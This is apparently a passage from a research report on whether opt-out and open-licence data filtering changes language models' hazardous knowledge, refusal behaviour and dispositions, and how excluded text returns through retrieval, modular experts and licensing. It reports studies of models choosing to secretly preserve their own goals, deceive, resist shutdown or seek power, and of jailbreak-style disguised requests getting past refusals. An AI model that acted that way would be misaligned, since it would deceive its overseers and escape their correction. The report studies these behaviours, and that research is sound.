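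Comma scores about as well on MMLU as the unfiltered model in the hazard experiments, and Apertus scores about as well as OLMo 2, which did not apply retroactive opt-outs. These scores come from different papers with slightly different methods, but it would be surprising if Comma or Apertus scored near chance on WMDP. Both models and the questions are public, so anyone could check, and the test would take hours.

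Such scores would not show how much the consent rule contributed, because the models also differ in size, training length and data. Running WMDP on Fan and colleagues' matched models would isolate the effect of opt-outs, but those models are so small that they may have too little knowledge of biology for a loss to show up in their scores. A better experiment would be to train a larger matched pair and a third model with the hazard filter, then compare all three on the same questions.

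### Using both kinds of filter

A developer who wants to respect refusals and limit hazardous knowledge can apply both filters. The share of documents lost depends on how much the filters overlap. If refusals and hazards are unrelated, then in a corpus of a million documents the opt-out filter removes 80,000 and the keyword filter removes 84,200, with about 6,700 removed by both. The total loss is about 157,000 documents, or 16 per cent. Replacing the keyword filter with the extra-weak filter reduces the loss to about 9 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the extra-weak filter but left it out of their comparison of proxy scores, so it is unclear how much protection such a light filter gives.

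The trade-off is harder for developers who use only openly licensed text. They depend more on research papers, the kind of text a hazard filter removes most. The keyword list flagged about 8.3 million documents in the cooldown data of *Deep Ignorance*. If nearly all were papers, it flagged about a quarter of the papers there, and the same rate would remove about 9 per cent of the Comma dataset. The Common Pile team already repeated much of its text and would have to repeat the rest even more. A good classifier would therefore help this team more than it would help a developer who can use the whole web.

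Most of the knowledge lost would be in biology and medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text, their largest model also became noticeably worse at biology questions, while its performance on other subjects hardly changed. A hazard filter aimed at pathogens could similarly weaken a model's knowledge of ordinary medicine, the one field where respecting opt-outs may already reduce what models know.

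## Whether exclusion changes what models refuse

A developer who leaves hazardous knowledge in a model can still train it to decline dangerous requests. Excluding text from pretraining might change how the model responds to this safety training, and a licence rule might also remove some of the examples that teach refusals. No published study appears to have measured either effect directly. The closest experiments suggest that an opt-out filter would change refusals only slightly, but the effect of licence rules is much less clear.

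### How post-training teaches refusals

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text a user supplies, so a harmful question often leads to an answer. Developers usually change this in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

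```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse)) ] )
```

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this step began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

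The model learns to refuse more if the preferred answers to harmful requests are refusals, but it can lose refusals it learned in the first step if most pairs reward helpful answers. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured this loss in a model with 1 billion parameters, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points during DPO on a general set of preferences.

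Pretraining could affect refusals because a model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies have not settled whether the internal structure behind refusals exists before post-training.

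### Twenty-five data recipes with the same safety training

Chang and colleagues ran the best available test of the pretraining route. They compared 25 data recipes, each a source corpus with its own filtering, deduplication and mixing. For each recipe, they used three 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The three models differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text.

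The team gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then counted how often the 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests. A classifier labelled the answers but mislabelled many refusals as compliance. After a correction for those errors, the models failed to refuse 27.8 per cent of the time on average, and the averages for each recipe ranged from 24.6 to 34.7 per cent.

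| Source of the variation between models | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Order of the post-training examples | 19% | 11–37% |

The data recipe appears to influence refusals most, but the intervals are wide and the ranking depends on which classifier labels the answers. With a second classifier, the recipe's share of the variation fell to 23 per cent and the pretraining run's share rose to 49 per cent. On harmless requests, the recipe explained only 12 per cent of the variation in refusals, while the pretraining run explained 72 per cent.

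Which requests a model failed to refuse depended even more on the run. Failure rates across requests correlated at 0.984 between two post-trained copies of one pretrained model, 0.811 between two runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. A developer who retrains a model on a compliant corpus should therefore expect it to fail on somewhat different requests, even if the opt-outs don't change its overall refusal rate.

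### What happened when a recipe lost one source

None of the 25 recipes was chosen on the basis of consent, but a few differ only in that one source is missing. Four are versions of Dolma 1.7, a public corpus, with something removed. Flan, in the last row, is a large collection of tasks written as instructions.

| Recipe | Failures to refuse, as labelled | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 54.5% | 28.7% |
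| Without Reddit | 53.8% | 28.4% |
| Without code | 53.6% | 28.2% |
| Without code or maths | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Without Flan | 50.8% | 26.7% |

All four removals made the models refuse slightly more often, but chance could explain each difference. Chang and colleagues estimate that a recipe's average over three pretraining runs has a standard error of about 2 points on the scale of the first column, so the difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Dropping Reddit changed the rate by 0.7 points, and dropping Flan changed it by 3.7.

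The Reddit comparison comes closest to an opt-out, because it removes one large site and keeps the rest of the corpus. An opt-out filter removes text from many more sites, but it removed only 8 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens and hardly changed the mix of topics, so it is unlikely to change refusal rates by more than a few points.

An open-licence filter changes the mix far more, and some severe filters did shift the results. The recipe with the highest failure rate, 34.7 per cent, kept only the 3 per cent of a web corpus called DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational. The rate for DCLM-Baseline itself was 25.7 per cent. But another heavily filtered recipe, which kept the top tenth of a different web corpus, had the lowest rate, 24.6 per cent. Heavy filtering can apparently push refusals in either direction, so we can't predict from these results what would happen with openly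 licensed text.

A direct test would need many models. When Chang and colleagues represented each recipe by a single model, they got the order of two recipes wrong in 23.4 per cent of comparisons. The standard error for a single model is 3.44 points, so the number of pretraining runs per corpus, n, needed to detect a difference of 2 points is given by

```
2 × √2 × 3.44 / √n = 2,  so n ≈ 24
```

Training 24 compliant and 24 non-compliant models, at about 745 hours of processor time each, would take roughly 36,000 hours. A well-funded laboratory could do this, but it is far more training than Fan and colleagues did to measure lost ability, which involved a single pair of models.

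### The last text before post-training

The timing of a document may matter as much as its presence. Lu and colleagues took a model partly trained on 49 billion tokens and continued its training in six branches of 500 million tokens each. Two branches used ordinary web pages that had passed different quality filters. The other four used mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, and "safety text", which presents harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and then criticises or revises the drafts. All six then had identical post-training.

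After supervised fine-tuning, the branches refused about equally often, but DPO then lowered their refusal rates by different amounts. The rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on educational web pages and by 24.0 points in the safety-text branch. This 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three repeats of post-training, and using reinforcement learning instead of DPO produced a similar gap. In the other four branches, the refusal rate fell by about as much as in the educational-web branch or slightly less.

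This result is mildly reassuring about opt-outs. Swapping one set of ordinary web pages for another, which is roughly what an opt-out filter does, gave little or no protection and did no obvious harm. Removing safety text could matter more. Such text helped only when it came last, and its effect nearly disappeared when the final stretch was a tiny part of training. A developer who puts safety text in the cooldown and later has to remove it might therefore end up with a model that loses its refusals more easily.

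The safety text came partly from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm. Its licence forbids commercial use, so a developer who accepts only open licences could not use it.

### Licences on the safety examples

The same problem arises in post-training. PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used collection of safety preferences, has a non-commercial licence. WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers, has the ODC-By licence, which allows any use with credit. A developer who uses only openly licensed data can use WildGuardMix but not PKU-SafeRLHF, although both serve the same purpose.

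*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the Apertus technical report, describes how the developers applied a rule of this kind to their post-training data. They accepted a dataset only if its licence permitted redistribution and commercial use. They rejected datasets with non-commercial or unclear licences, and those with "share-alike" licences, which require any adaptation to carry the same terms. If a dataset combined several others, they checked each component's licence. They also dropped sources whose providers had opted out through robots.txt. Their licence rule is stricter than the Common Pile's, which accepts share-alike text such as Wikipedia.

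The team tested the licence rule by fine-tuning a partly trained 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on two versions of Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions, one with the rule applied and one without. They had already removed examples that overlapped with the test questions from both versions. The rule lowered the score on ToxiGen, which here tests whether a model can recognise a subtly toxic statement, from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. The largest losses were on two versions of the MMLU exam, and they account for the whole fall in the average across thirteen benchmarks. None of the thirteen measures refusals, so the experiment does not show whether the rule changes what models refuse. A model that is worse at recognising toxic statements might also be worse at recognising requests it should decline, but the team did not test this.

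The final Apertus mixture contains few safety examples. Of its 4.2 million examples, about 10,800 come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and another 46,800 come from a set that combines safety with ordinary chat. Together they make up at most 1.4 per cent of the mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture in which 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, or 7 per cent, concerned safety. Licences alone don't explain the small share in Apertus, because WildGuardMix is missing from the published list even though its licence appears to meet the rule.

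Safety examples are much easier to replace than newspapers or medical journals, because a developer needs tens of thousands of them, compared with billions of tokens of pretraining text, and can write new ones. The Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven principles, one of which covers preventing harm and refusing harmful requests. In preference training, another language model scored answers on controversial subjects by how well they followed the charter. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, almost everyone who had an opinion supported the principle on harm.

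Other public collections can also replace excluded safety data. In one check, Chang and colleagues replaced all the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from five other public sources. However, a strict licence rule would exclude one of the five, PKU-SafeRLHF, so a developer with such a rule would have fewer sources to choose from.

### How Apertus scored on safety tests

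Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished models with others on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to harmful output. "Disguised" requests use simple tricks people have devised to get around a model's training.

| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1 | 12.0 |
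| EuroLLM 9B | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 17.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1 | 10.1 |

On plain requests, the larger Apertus model did about as well as OLMo 2 32B and much better than Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are consistent with a test set of 320 requests, which would mean that Apertus and OLMo differed by only two. The smaller Apertus model did worse than OLMo 2 7B, with about 52 failures compared with OLMo's 13, but slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B.

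Both Apertus models did badly on disguised requests, mainly because their developers did not try to make them resist such requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away, and the developers argued that strict safety training also makes a model less useful. They left this protection to separate safeguards that companies would add when deploying the models.

These scores don't show that respecting consent makes a model's output more harmful. Llama, whose developers did not apply the Apertus filters, scores about the same as Apertus, while the other models range from much better to somewhat worse. Differences in post-training could easily produce a spread this large. The test also counts only harmful output, so a model could score well because it misunderstood a request or lacked the knowledge to answer it.

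The technical report justifies measures including honoring opt-outs and removing personal data and toxic text on the grounds that later safety training cannot reliably contain dangerous information in an open-weight model. This is a weak reason for honoring opt-outs, because an opt-out filter probably leaves most hazardous text in place.

### Whether removing toxic text helps

Developers who filter by consent often remove toxic text as well, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in behaviour. The training data for Apertus, for example, excludes the most toxic 5 per cent of documents. Hernández-Cano and colleagues identified these with classifiers trained on passages that annotators had scored for violence, abuse, and bias about race, gender, religion or disability. They treated any passage with a score above zero as toxic.

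They did not apply this filter to FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Edu, code or mathematics because they thought those datasets had already been selected strictly enough. FineWeb-Edu was the main source of English in the first stage of training, so the filter affected less of the English text than the 5 per cent figure suggests. An educational classifier probably removes most abusive pages anyway, but it also removes many harmless ones.

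Removing toxic text from training data does not necessarily make the finished model less toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first but were easier to correct afterwards. They were also better at classifying toxic passages, and their internal representation of toxicity was less mixed up with other concepts. However, toxicity became harder to control again when the corpus contained too much toxic text.

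*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues (2025), instead builds human preferences into pretraining, rather than leaving the correction of bad behaviour to later stages. Despite this difference, Tice and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that some toxic content in pretraining helps a model learn what to avoid and can make it safer in the end. On this view, the useful distinction is between toxic text that developers present with context or correct later and toxic text they leave unaddressed.

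A developer comparing refusals should hold the toxicity filter constant. If a compliant model's training data excludes both opted-out and toxic pages, either exclusion could explain a change in its refusals, and the two might have opposite effects. The matched models of Fan and colleagues avoid this problem, but nobody appears to have given them safety training and compared their refusals.

### Text about AI and wider dispositions

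A model that refuses harmful requests might still deceive its users, resist being switched off or seek power without being asked to do anything harmful. Tice and colleagues tested whether models pick up such tendencies from what people write about AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI systems.

One model was trained on the ordinary corpus. A second was trained on a version without most discussion of AI or stories about hostile robots and similar characters, with other text repeated to make up the difference. Two more were trained with added synthetic documents, which amounted to about 1 per cent of the training text. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed AI systems facing the same temptations and behaving well.

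The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the bad option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
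|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model's 45 per cent in the first set is close to the 50 per cent that random choices would give, so it is weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model hostile. The fall to 9 per cent is much more striking, and the similar result on situations the new documents did not cover suggests the model learned more than a list of answers. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with added good examples.

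The study is limited because the team trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. After post-training, however, the model trained with added stories of bad behaviour chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model, which fits the finding that early exposure to bad examples can make later correction easier. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users and did not directly address deception or power-seeking. A model can therefore learn to refuse well without learning much about how to behave in these other situations.

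Opt-outs would change this behaviour only if they changed the balance of text about AI. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and the rate of bad choices in the first set fell by 14 percentage points. An opt-out filter would remove far less of this material. As with hazardous documents, the share of such text in the corpus stays the same if the sites that publish it opt out at the average rate, and falls by 22 per cent if they opt out as often as C4's largest sources did in 2024.

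If the effect were proportional, losing 22 per cent of this text would lower the rate of bad choices by about 3 points. This estimate is probably too high, because people also discuss AI on blogs, on forums and in research papers, whose owners may opt out less often than newspapers do.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. Newspapers publish both alarming stories about AI and reports of systems that work well, and nobody seems to have measured how the tone of opted-out text differs from the rest. If the sites that opt out are more balanced than the others, filtering them out could make the remaining discussion of AI slightly more negative.

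An open-licence filter would change this material more. It would remove most modern science fiction, which is still in copyright, but keep plot summaries on Wikipedia and openly licensed research papers, including those that describe how AI systems might deceive their developers. The resulting corpus might have fewer fictional villains and a larger share of technical writing about how AI can fail. No experiment has tested how training on that mixture would affect a model.

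A developer worried about either filter could add text instead of trying to restore what the filter removed. Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added the good examples only in the last billion tokens before post-training, where the examples made up 500 million tokens. The finished model then chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples appeared throughout pretraining. Depending on the method, the added text lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

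## How excluded material returns to a model

The contents of a document excluded from pretraining can still appear in a chatbot's answers. Republished copies get past opt-out filters. Even if a filter caught every copy, the chatbot could learn the contents from another model trained on the document. The developer can also attach a store or module that holds the text, let the chatbot look it up on the web, or pay the owner for it. These routes differ in which abilities they restore and how much control they leave the owner.

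### Text written by another model

A developer who is short of openly licensed text can use an existing model to generate more. If that model was trained on unlicensed web pages, its output may contain some of what it learned from them, even though the pages themselves are not in the new corpus.

Kandpal and colleagues keep the output of models trained on unlicensed text out of the Common Pile because it is not yet legally settled whether a developer may put an open licence on it. They do include one kind of machine output, transcripts of more than 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos, which they made with OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper. This is easy to defend because the words in a transcript come from the speaker.

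Nguyen and colleagues use generated text in MixtureVitae because strictly permissive sources contain little written-out reasoning and few conversations. The generating model must have a permissive licence, and the "seed" text it starts from must be permissively licensed or in the public domain. They put the generated text in their lowest-risk category, alongside public-domain works.

The MixtureVitae rule may well reduce legal risk, but it does little for the people whose writing trained the generating model. For example, one of MixtureVitae's instruction sets comes from Phi-3, which Microsoft released under the permissive MIT licence without publishing the training text. Bloggers cannot find out whether their posts helped produce those instructions. An opt-out filter can't help them either, because it identifies documents by web address and generated documents don't have one.

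How much excluded material returns depends on what the model writes. A worked arithmetic problem teaches a method and contains almost nothing from any particular publisher. A generated article about a disease could contain facts from a health site that opted out. MixtureVitae also includes web pages rephrased by a model, which probably stay closer to their sources. Hazardous knowledge could return the same way, although a developer can also filter generated text for hazards.

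### A store used only while answering

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and material under permissive software licences. The training data was 59 per cent code and 27 per cent law. They kept legally risky text (copyrighted books, news and private emails) out of the parameters by putting it in a separate datastore, which the model uses only while it produces an answer.

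They tried two ways of using the store. Retrieval in context finds the passage most similar to the prompt and places it in front of the prompt. Nearest-neighbour lookup works one token at a time. It finds places in the store where the preceding words resemble the current ones, checks which token came next there, and mixes the result into the model's own prediction:

```
P(next token) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(store)
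```

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.7, the model alone gives the right name a probability of 1 per cent, and the store gives it 60 per cent. The combined probability is then about 19 per cent.

The table gives perplexity (lower is better). Pythia is a model of similar size trained on the Pile, which includes many copyrighted sources.

| Test text | SILO without a store | With retrieval in context | With nearest-neighbour lookup | Pythia |
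|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| **Average of eight kinds** | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Nearest-neighbour lookup closed 91 per cent of the average gap, and retrieval in context closed 27 per cent:

```
(19.0 − 12.0) / (19.0 − 11.3) ≈ 0.91
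(19.0 − 16.9) / (19.0 − 11.3) ≈ 0.27
```

The 91 per cent average is a best case, because each test had its own store of the same kind of text. The news test, for example, used a store of news. A general assistant would need one store for everything. On books, lookup closed only 28 per cent of the gap, well below the average. Pythia also improves when given a store, and then outperforms SILO again.

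The store gives owners much more control than parameters do. Min and colleagues tested this with the seven Harry Potter books, measuring perplexity on each book while the store held the other six. Perplexity averaged 12.9, compared with 17.4 without a store. Deleting the series from the store raised it to 16.5, which undid four-fifths of the gain without retraining. But owners must know their text is in the store before they can ask for its removal, and Min and colleagues note that a developer may still need permission to put it there. The store also doesn't prevent the model from copying passages word for word.

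These results come from a small model in 2023. Chatbots that search the web generally use retrieval in context, which is faster and works with any model. Current models are far better at using text in a prompt, so the 27 per cent probably understates how much retrieval in context restores today. Five of SILO's seven authors later worked on a system that stores restricted text in removable parameters instead.

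### Modules that an owner can withdraw

That system is FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token.

Ai2 first trains an ordinary model on public web text. A data owner, such as a newspaper, downloads it and copies the sub-networks that will become the owner's expert. The owner trains this copy and a short list of numbers that the router uses to match text to the expert, while everything else stays frozen. The owner sends Ai2 the expert and the numbers, but never the text. The experts can work together because each one was trained alongside the same frozen model.

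The team simulated all seven owners in the experiment with text it already had, including news articles from a web crawl and Reddit posts. The table compares the public model, which has 7 billion parameters, with the combined model, which has 37 billion and uses 20 billion of them at a time.

| Test | Public model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 60.4 |
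| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| **Average of all tests** | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The average rose by 10 points, or 24 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 41 per cent, which does not follow from these averages. About half of the gain came from maths and code, and a developer could have found much of the code under open licences. News and creative writing are closer to what publishers withhold. Scores rose by 5 points for news writing and 14 for poetry, but another language model assigned those scores.

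Keeping the owners' data apart moderately lowered performance compared with training on all of it together with more computing power. In a smaller trial with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on the combined text scored 46.3 with the same computing power, and 51.5 with twice as much computing power and all the data.

To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes the expert and its router entry. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores on news writing fell and other scores hardly changed. Deletion removes what the model learned from that owner's copy of the text, because the other parameters stayed frozen during training, though a slight trace may remain in the router if the team tunes it afterwards. Deletion does not remove everything the model knows about the news, because the public model may have learned the same facts from Wikipedia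 or republished articles. The team measured the effect with test scores and did not ask the model about particular stories. Anyone who has downloaded the full model also keeps the expert.

An expert can also leak some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and let it continue each one ten times. It produced a near-copy of 0.7 per cent of the documents, compared with 0.1 per cent for the public model, which had not been trained on them. They recommend adding formal privacy protection if the text is sensitive.

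Later projects have made the modules smaller. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces most full-size experts with compact approximations. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the best version of FlexMoRE outperforms a comparable full-size system with less than a third of the parameters. FlexMoRE's Danish developers want hospitals and public bodies to be able to contribute to a model without handing over their records.

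Each expert's data is harder to keep separate in post-training than in pretraining. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers works for pretraining but not for post-training. Its method instead lets each expert's training change those layers and then averages the results, so deleting an expert would leave traces of its data in the average. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that removing an expert but keeping the averaged parameters does not achieve perfect unlearning.

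### Modules for hazardous knowledge

Some researchers have a legitimate need for hazardous knowledge, so developers might want to switch it on for them and off for everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method needed one training run instead of five.

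This method could satisfy a safety team but not an owner who refused to let their text be used for training. In the test with real virology papers, about half of the batches also updated the shared parameters. The public version of the model can therefore be poor at virology even though its remaining parameters were trained on virology papers.

When the classifier makes mistakes, deliberately training on hazardous text can work better than filtering it out. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. A few unlabelled Spanish documents quickly made filtering less effective. A method that trains on Spanish but reserves parameters for it was less affected, because even the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters.

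Removing a module works less well if the model already had the knowledge before the module was added. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added experts to finished models and trained them to take over hazardous biology. In Intern-S2, removing these experts lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent. Further unlearning lowered it to 29.6, close to guessing. After ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, the version without the experts scored 55.0, still well below the 82.0 that a standard unlearning method ended at.

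### Pages fetched while the chatbot answers

A model that wasn't trained on an article can still use it when a user asks for the page. AI companies run separate bots for training, for search and for fetching pages that users request, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*.

| Company | Collects training text | Indexes pages for search | Fetches a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
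| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A site that blocks only GPTBot has opted out of OpenAI's training, but ChatGPT can still find and quote its pages. Some owners want this because search can bring them visitors. In that survey, 15 of the 18 startup websites that blocked a training crawler allowed every AI search crawler.

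Site owners have less control over fetches that a user triggers. OpenAI tells them that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. An earlier version of its documentation applied the rules to all three OpenAI bots, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity takes a similar view of its user bot, while Anthropic says that its three bots all follow robots.txt.

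OpenAI's argument has some merit, since the same person could open the page in a browser. But a browser shows the site's advertisements and subscription offers, and a chatbot's summary usually doesn't. Separate bot names also don't help if a company hides its bot's identity. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a report by Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared bots in 2025 to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its crawler.

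Live retrieval restores particular facts well and can supply ones newer than the training data. It is less likely to restore a general skill, such as the feel for everyday situations that models trained on open text lack, because no single page teaches it. Retrieval also weakens the filtering of hazardous material, so a developer who removes virology papers from pretraining would have to screen search results too.

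Fetched pages can even be used to train a later model. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) points out that text fetched by ChatGPT-User may appear in a user's chat, which could then become training data. A block on GPTBot does not cover this case, but the shared training signal of October 2026 should.

### Buying permission

A robots.txt file cannot be used to specify a price or a licence, as *terms.txt* notes, so owners who want payment usually have to negotiate in private. The companies involved publish only outlines of these agreements, but two from 2025 differ on whether the AI company may train on the material. In January, the news agency AFP agreed to let Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, use its stories to answer questions, but did not let Mistral train on them. In May, the *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon both for display in products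 such as Alexa and for training Amazon's models.

When a contract ends, Mistral can disconnect AFP's stories from its chatbot, but Amazon cannot simply delete the *Times* from a model that has trained on it. A developer that has no contract and respects the newspaper's opt-out cannot use articles that a richer competitor can lawfully use.

A publisher may license work without the author's consent. In 2024 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis gave Microsoft access to its research, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. A licensed scientific archive can also contain hazardous papers that a filter would remove.

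### Weights or deployed system

A developer who claims to exclude some text should say whether the claim concerns the model's weights or the deployed system. A chatbot may quote the city-budget article from the opening example even if the developer kept it out of every stage of training. Safety evaluators also need to test the chatbot with search both on and off, because a low score on hazardous biology with search off shows little about what users can get with it on.
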